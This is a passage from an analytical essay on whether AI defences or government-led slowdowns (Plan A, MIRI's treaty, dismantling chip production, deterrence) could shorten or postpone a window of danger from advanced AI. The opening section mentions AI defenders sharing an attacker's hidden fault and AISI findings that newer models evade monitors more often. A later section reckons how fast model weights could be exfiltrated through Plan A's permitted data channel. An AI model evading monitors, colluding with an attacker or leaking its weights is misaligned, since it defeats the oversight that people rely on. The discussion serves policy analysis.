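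But similar training may also give the defending AIs the attacker's hidden fault. If there is a 20 percent chance that they share it and would help the attacker or ignore what it does, containment fails at least 20 percent of the time, however many defenders there are. Defenders trained in very different ways would reduce this danger, but they might miss more of the flaws that the attacker finds.

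There is very little direct evidence on how soon defences could contain dangerous AI. AISI's simulated networks have had no active defenders, so the results show how well AI attacks but not how well other AI could stop it. AISI also found that newer models evade monitors more often, which is a bad sign, but it tested them in weak simulated sandboxes. Historical wars between people and the NCSC's reports about criminals who use AI agents are no more direct as evidence.

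A useful experiment would repeat AISI's test with a second AI of the same generation defending the network. Researchers could vary how many copies defended it and whether they needed human approval to act. If the attacker still won against ten or a hundred defenders, Karnofsky's strategy would look much weaker. A loss to even one defender would strengthen the case that defences could close the window. The result would apply only to computer networks, though, and as Herd points out, an attacker can choose a field where defence is weaker.

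## Whether governments can postpone the window, and for how long

By most estimates, alignment will take longer than the forecasts allow, and so will many defences. Governments could try to gain the extra time by slowing AI down, but a slowdown lowers the risk only if it delays dangerous AI more than it delays the work of making AI safe.

Suppose that without a slowdown, somebody can build dangerous AI in 2030 and every builder is using a reliable alignment method by 2036. Suppose also that the hazard is 10 percent a year while the window is open. The table applies the same ten-year delay to different dates.

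| What the delay moves | Dangerous AI buildable | Alignment adopted | Years of danger | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no slowdown) | 2030 | 2036 | 6 | 45% |
| Only the first date | 2040 | 2036 | 0 | 0% |
| Both dates | 2040 | 2046 | 6 | 45% |
| Only the second date | 2030 | 2046 | 16 | 80% |

Governments have to hold back dangerous AI while alignment research continues if they want to delay only the date when dangerous AI becomes buildable. If they stop both kinds of work for ten years, people face the same danger ten years later. The worst case is a slowdown that starts when somebody is already running dangerous AI, and that delays the research that would have made it safe. A real slowdown would probably mix these effects. If it delayed dangerous AI by ten years and alignment by six, two years of danger would remain, with a risk of 18 percent.

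### How Plan A would work

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, contains the most detailed proposal for a slowdown. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. In the group's scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing, but a deal between the United States and China delays it to 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction.

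Neither country trusts the other, so each has to be able to check what the other is doing. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains how in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies design and only a few factories make. They trace existing chips through customer records and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres, where each side's inspectors can see what the other is running. The monitoring equipment would take one to two years to get ready, so work on it has to start by about 2028 if superintelligence is due in 2030.

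The slowdown begins in 2029 with a halt of about six months to large-scale AI research. In the early 2030s companies train stronger models again, under a limit that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI about as capable as the best human experts, and huge numbers of copies of that AI work on alignment. Around 2040, once people are confident in the results, they hand some powers to aligned AI systems, and superintelligence follows.

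Whether Plan A postpones the window until 2040 depends on whether people can control the AI systems of the mid-2030s. In the comments on Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, Mitchell Porter argues that nobody can control millions of AI geniuses, however strict the rules. He expects them to produce superintelligence within a few years. If he is right, Plan A would open the window in the mid-2030s and keep it open.

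The AI Futures Project replies that the AIs at this stage would be kept in guarded data centres and watched by AIs from other companies and countries, so safety wouldn't depend on their being aligned. If these measures can't contain expert-level AI, it says, the two countries should pause at a lower level of capability. This rule is sensible, but inspectors would have to find out that control is failing before it fails badly.

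The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*'s limit on what can leave a research data centre also looks weaker than claimed. The plan allows about one megabyte a second. At that speed, the weights of a one-terabyte model, about the size of today's largest open ones, could leave in 12 days if they had the whole channel. Alexander writes that a model's weights would take decades to get out, but that would require a model hundreds of times larger. Everything that leaves also goes into a public database, so somebody might notice in time.

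### Hidden chips

The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors would find 98.5 percent of existing chips. It assumes that a country might hide the rest and use them to build dangerous AI.

In the discussion under *AI 2040*, the group gives a hidden Chinese project computing power equal to about 500,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The world has the equivalent of about 200 million at the start of 2029. These figures fit if the 1.5 percent refers to China's chips, as Alexander's wording implies, and not to the world's, since 1.5 percent of 200 million is 3 million. On that reading, China would have about 33 million, or 17 percent of the world's total. That is somewhat more than the roughly 10 percent of AI computing power that has gone to China since 2022, but it's the right order of magnitude.

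About half of the 200 million chips are used for AI research, so the hidden project has a two-hundredth of the world's research computing power. The group also describes a gap of about thirtyfold, which compares the project with what the leading labs had before the deal.

One reader asked why the hidden project would need more than ten years when the scenario puts open racing only about a year from superintelligence. The group answered that computing power drives progress, and the project has very little. Kokotajlo and Lifland's figure implies a shorter delay. They put progress at 22 percent of normal speed with a thirtieth of the computing power, so a year's work would take four and a half years. But AI researchers need chips too. A project with a thirtieth of the chips could run only a thirtieth as many of them, and in the square-root model a year's research would then take 30 years. The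 group's "more than ten years" lies between these figures, but the range is wide.

Ideas from other companies' research would help a hidden project. Plan A makes companies publish nearly all their research, and the group's very rough guess is that about 67 percent of algorithmic progress would reach hidden projects as a result. The group guesses 47 percent if researchers worked inside a secure site and released only censored reports, and 14 percent if they could never leave or send anything out. It still prefers publication because it worries more about bad regulation than about hidden projects, and because outside experts can find mistakes only in work they can see.

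Overall, the group estimates about a 10 percent chance that a hidden project surpasses top human experts by 2040 without anyone detecting it.

### How long a deal would last

The deal is more likely to fail openly. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the group estimates about a 48 percent chance of the deal collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were constant, it would be about 6 percent a year, and the deal would have a 72 percent chance of lasting five years intact, a 27 percent chance of lasting 20 and a 14 percent chance of lasting 30.

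Arms control has a mixed record. The American and Russian treaties on long-range nuclear weapons lasted a few decades. Russia suspended its participation in the last one in 2023, and that treaty expired in 2026. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal a little over two years after it took effect.

The yearly risk might fall as checking improves. *Plan A by AI 2040* argues that reliable lie detectors would make the deal much more stable, because leaders who planned to cheat would need an excuse for refusing a test. In the scenario, such detectors arrive in 2037, when the deal has only three years left. In one reply, the group estimates about a two-in-three chance that they would work by that stage.

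### When anyone's hardware is enough

Inspectors can watch a few hundred giant data centres but not every university computer room, so the deal stops working once university computers are powerful enough to train dangerous AI. Alexander thinks the two countries should get what they want from the deal before then, which means within a few decades.

The table shows how long it would take for the cost of a $10 billion training run to fall to $1 million, which a well-funded laboratory could afford. It uses the yearly gains from the earlier cost estimates, 3.5-fold in algorithms and 1.4-fold in chips.

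| What keeps improving | Yearly fall in cost | Time until the run costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms and chips, at the usual pace | 4.9-fold | 6 years |
| Chips at the usual pace, algorithms at half the pace | 2.6-fold | 10 years |
| Chips only | 1.4-fold | 27 years |

Alexander's figure of a few decades therefore holds only if algorithmic progress almost stops. One commenter doubts that governments could slow algorithmic progress more than twofold, imagining an overworked American regulator arguing with Indian and European regulators about what counts as a dangerous technique. A twofold slowdown would leave about ten years, just enough for Plan A.

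The AI Futures Project wants most progress in the 2030s to come from more chips instead of better algorithms, because governments can count and destroy chips, but nobody can take back an algorithm once it is discovered. It also expects companies to spend less on finding new algorithms if they have to share them immediately. Romeo Dean, one of the scenario's authors, conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation. So the length of the delay depends heavily on how well regulators can judge research they may barely understand.

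### A more efficient way to learn

All these figures assume fairly smooth progress in algorithms, but some critics expect a sudden jump. Human brains learn from far less data than today's AI models, so somebody might find a method that needs much less computing power. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks that once such a method is known, tens of thousands of actors around the world could train superintelligence from scratch. A hidden project would then have far more chips than it needed, and Plan A's publication rule would give the method to everyone.

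The AI Futures Project replies that big jumps needing little computing power have been rare. People have long thought about brain-like designs without success, which suggests that finding one is hard. The group would worry more if someone showed that much more effort would go into the search under Plan A. There is reason to expect this, because Plan A creates enormous numbers of expert-level AIs, at least some of which would work on AI research. Inspectors would watch that work, but they would have to recognise a dangerous idea and stop its publication in time.

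One critic would make it a crime to share advanced AI research outside a small group of people with security clearance, including American and Chinese officials. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, pointed out that if the group found an extremely efficient method, both governments would know it, and each could run superintelligence without the other finding out. The secrecy that would keep out thousands of small actors would therefore also make a deal between the two governments harder to check.

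### Slower growth in computing power

Limits on chips would also limit experiments, and so might slow progress in algorithms. In 2025 Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker estimated the combined effect on the length of task that AI can complete. In their model, longer tasks require more training computation or better algorithms, and spending on computing power also pays for the experiments that improve algorithms. Computing power and task length had both grown at steady rates since 2019, so they concluded that the two growth rates are proportional, and that if computing power grows half as fast, task length takes twice as long to double.

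In a forecast based on OpenAI's own projection, in which the growth of its computing power slows, AI that could complete month-long tasks 80 percent of the time arrives seven years later than if past trends continued. This delay would not require a ban, and a treaty that restricted chips could add to it.

The estimate leaves out the possibility that AI takes over AI research and speeds up progress without more chips. This omission is serious because METR found that AI has already helped double the pace at Anthropic. A limit on chips would probably delay dangerous AI longest if governments imposed it before AI could do most of the research.

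A contributor to *AI 2040* from Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, prefers a version of Plan A built around such limits. Governments would restrict the supply of chips instead of allowing many new data centres, and would accept some progress in algorithms. The contributor thinks this alone could often gain 15 to 30 years.

### Halts, dismantling and threats

MIRI's proposed treaty has no planned end date. Countries would cap the size of training runs, track chips and ban research that makes dangerous AI easier to build. A fixed cap alone would not postpone the window for long. If the cap were a thousandth of the training run that dangerous AI needs today, algorithms improving 3.5-fold a year would make dangerous AI trainable within the cap in five and a half years. If the research ban slowed the improvement to 1.25-fold a year, this would take about 31 years. MIRI's longer halt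 therefore depends even more than Plan A on suppressing research.

The AI Futures Project presents a full shutdown, which it calls Plan S, as an alternative to Plan A that might even be better. It mainly worries that the shutdown would eventually end and leave the world where it started. One commenter adds that the world could end up worse off, because AI would advance much faster after the shutdown if factories had kept making better chips during it.

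Governments could avoid this by dismantling the chip industry. Another commenter suggests destroying many existing AI chips, the factories and the machines that print the smallest circuits, and thinks the industry would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild. China's experience fits the lower end of that range. It has been trying to make its own version of the most advanced printing machine since about 2019. Reuters reported that a team including former engineers from ASML, the Dutch company that makes these machines, completed a prototype in 2025. The government wants working chips from it by 2028. The AI Futures Project mainly objects that 100,000 hidden chips would matter far more if nobody else had many.

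Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on threats instead of a ban. Under their proposal, a country that saw a rival making a bid for superintelligence would sabotage the project, by cyberattack or, if necessary, by bombing its data centres. Each country would hold back because it expected the other to attack. Plan A borrows a similar threat to enforce its deal, and Hendrycks complained in the comments that the scenario had not credited the earlier proposal. (The group agreed to add a footnote.)

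| Proposal | How long it might hold | What it requires of costs |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | About 10 years | Dangerous AI still needs huge data centres in 2040 |
| MIRI's halt | Possibly decades | Bans on research nearly stop algorithms from improving |
| Dismantling the chip industry | As long as the ban lasts, plus 10 to 20 years | Better algorithms can't make up for old and scarce chips |
| Deterrence | No set limit | Projects stay large enough for a rival to find and attack |

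Deterrence could start soonest, because it doesn't need a treaty or new monitoring equipment. But it is meant to stop one country from suddenly getting ahead. Two rivals that advanced at the same speed might never attack each other, and both could end up with dangerous AI.

### If the delay ends early

Plan A lets more companies catch up with the leaders. The AI Futures Project wants this because it makes it harder for one company or country to seize power. One reader pointed out that it also means dozens of labs, instead of one or two, might be able to build superintelligence if the deal collapses.

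In the worked example, a two-year window that starts with one builder and ends with six carries a 30 percent risk. If 24 labs all started at the same time, the same two years would contain 48 actor-years, and at the same hazard of 5 percent per actor-year the risk would be 91 percent. Researchers would have to use the time gained to cut that hazard to about 0.7 percent just to keep the risk at 30 percent.

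The group's answer is to make progress reversible. According to 80,000 Hours, if the deal breaks down, each side would destroy the computing power the other had added since the deal began. Each country might control switches that disable the other's chips, for example, or companies might have to build their data centres where the rival could easily bomb them. Losing that computing power would slow everyone down again, but it wouldn't erase what the labs had learned. The arrangement would also give a country planning to leave the deal a strong reason to disable the switches first.

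### The case against delay

Other dangers continue while AI is delayed. Alexander mentions nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and thinks a long enough delay would do more harm than good. If these dangers carry a risk of 0.1 percent a year, an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the total risk is about 1 percent over ten years and 10 percent over a hundred. At 1 percent a year, the figures are 10 and 63 percent. A ten-year delay is therefore fairly easy to justify if it greatly reduces the danger from AI, but a halt lasting generations is not.

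Delay also means more deaths if aligned superintelligence could cure most diseases. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom weighs these deaths against the risk of catastrophe, counting only the interests of people alive today, and finds that even a high risk is often worth accepting. Giving extra weight to the worst off makes the best date for superintelligence even earlier. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment.

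By a rough calculation, whether a ten-year delay passes this kind of test depends on how much it reduces the risk of AI takeover. About 8 percent of people now alive will die in the next decade. Suppose aligned superintelligence would save everyone still living when it arrived, and misaligned superintelligence would kill them all. Greenblatt puts the risk of takeover at 75 percent under Plan E and 7 percent under Plan A. If the delay reduced the risk by that much, a person's chance of surviving would rise from 25 to 86 percent, and the delay would be worth it. If it only cut the risk from 20 to 15 percent, the chance of surviving would fall slightly, from 80 to 78 percent.

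Bostrom's conclusion therefore doesn't count against Plan A for someone who shares Greenblatt's estimates. Bostrom also leaves out the impersonal view, which gives most weight to humanity's long-term survival and would usually favour longer delays. If his brief pause before deployment lasted longer than the leading company's lead over its rivals, it would need something like Plan A's inspections to be in place already.

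Alexander argues that Plan A gives up few benefits, because expert-level AI could cure cancer by 2035 and produce enormous economic growth before superintelligence. Richard Ngo, who helped improve the plan, thinks AI would spread through the economy more slowly than it does in the scenario. If he is right, people would wait longer for the benefits with or without a slowdown.

Postponement is hardest to justify if superintelligence was never close. Naam calls superintelligence a made-up threat and regards Plan A's controls on computing as authoritarian. Mowshowitz strongly disagrees about the threat, but accepts that adopting the plan would be a very large mistake if superintelligence weren't coming before 2050.

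### Whether governments would agree

Friedman's main criticism is political. He argues that a scenario can't test whether a policy would work if its writers assume that governments will want it. Friedman reports that the individual authors give Plan A only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. Multiplying that by the 52 percent chance that the deal would stay intact for ten years gives only about a 2 to 8 percent chance of a successful ten-year delay of this kind.

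China might refuse a deal that left it permanently behind, and the United States might refuse one that gave up its lead. One reader of *AI 2040* objects that what is good for China may not be good for the few leaders who would have to sign. Another replies that without a deal those leaders would lose a race to superintelligence, and might then lose their power or their lives. This gives the leaders a reason to sign only if they believe superintelligence is near, and the same reader thinks they currently treat AI as just another important technology.

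People at the main Western AI labs have asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in a statement reproduced by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive and co-founders or chief scientists of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They asked for the ability to slow down but did not commit to using it.
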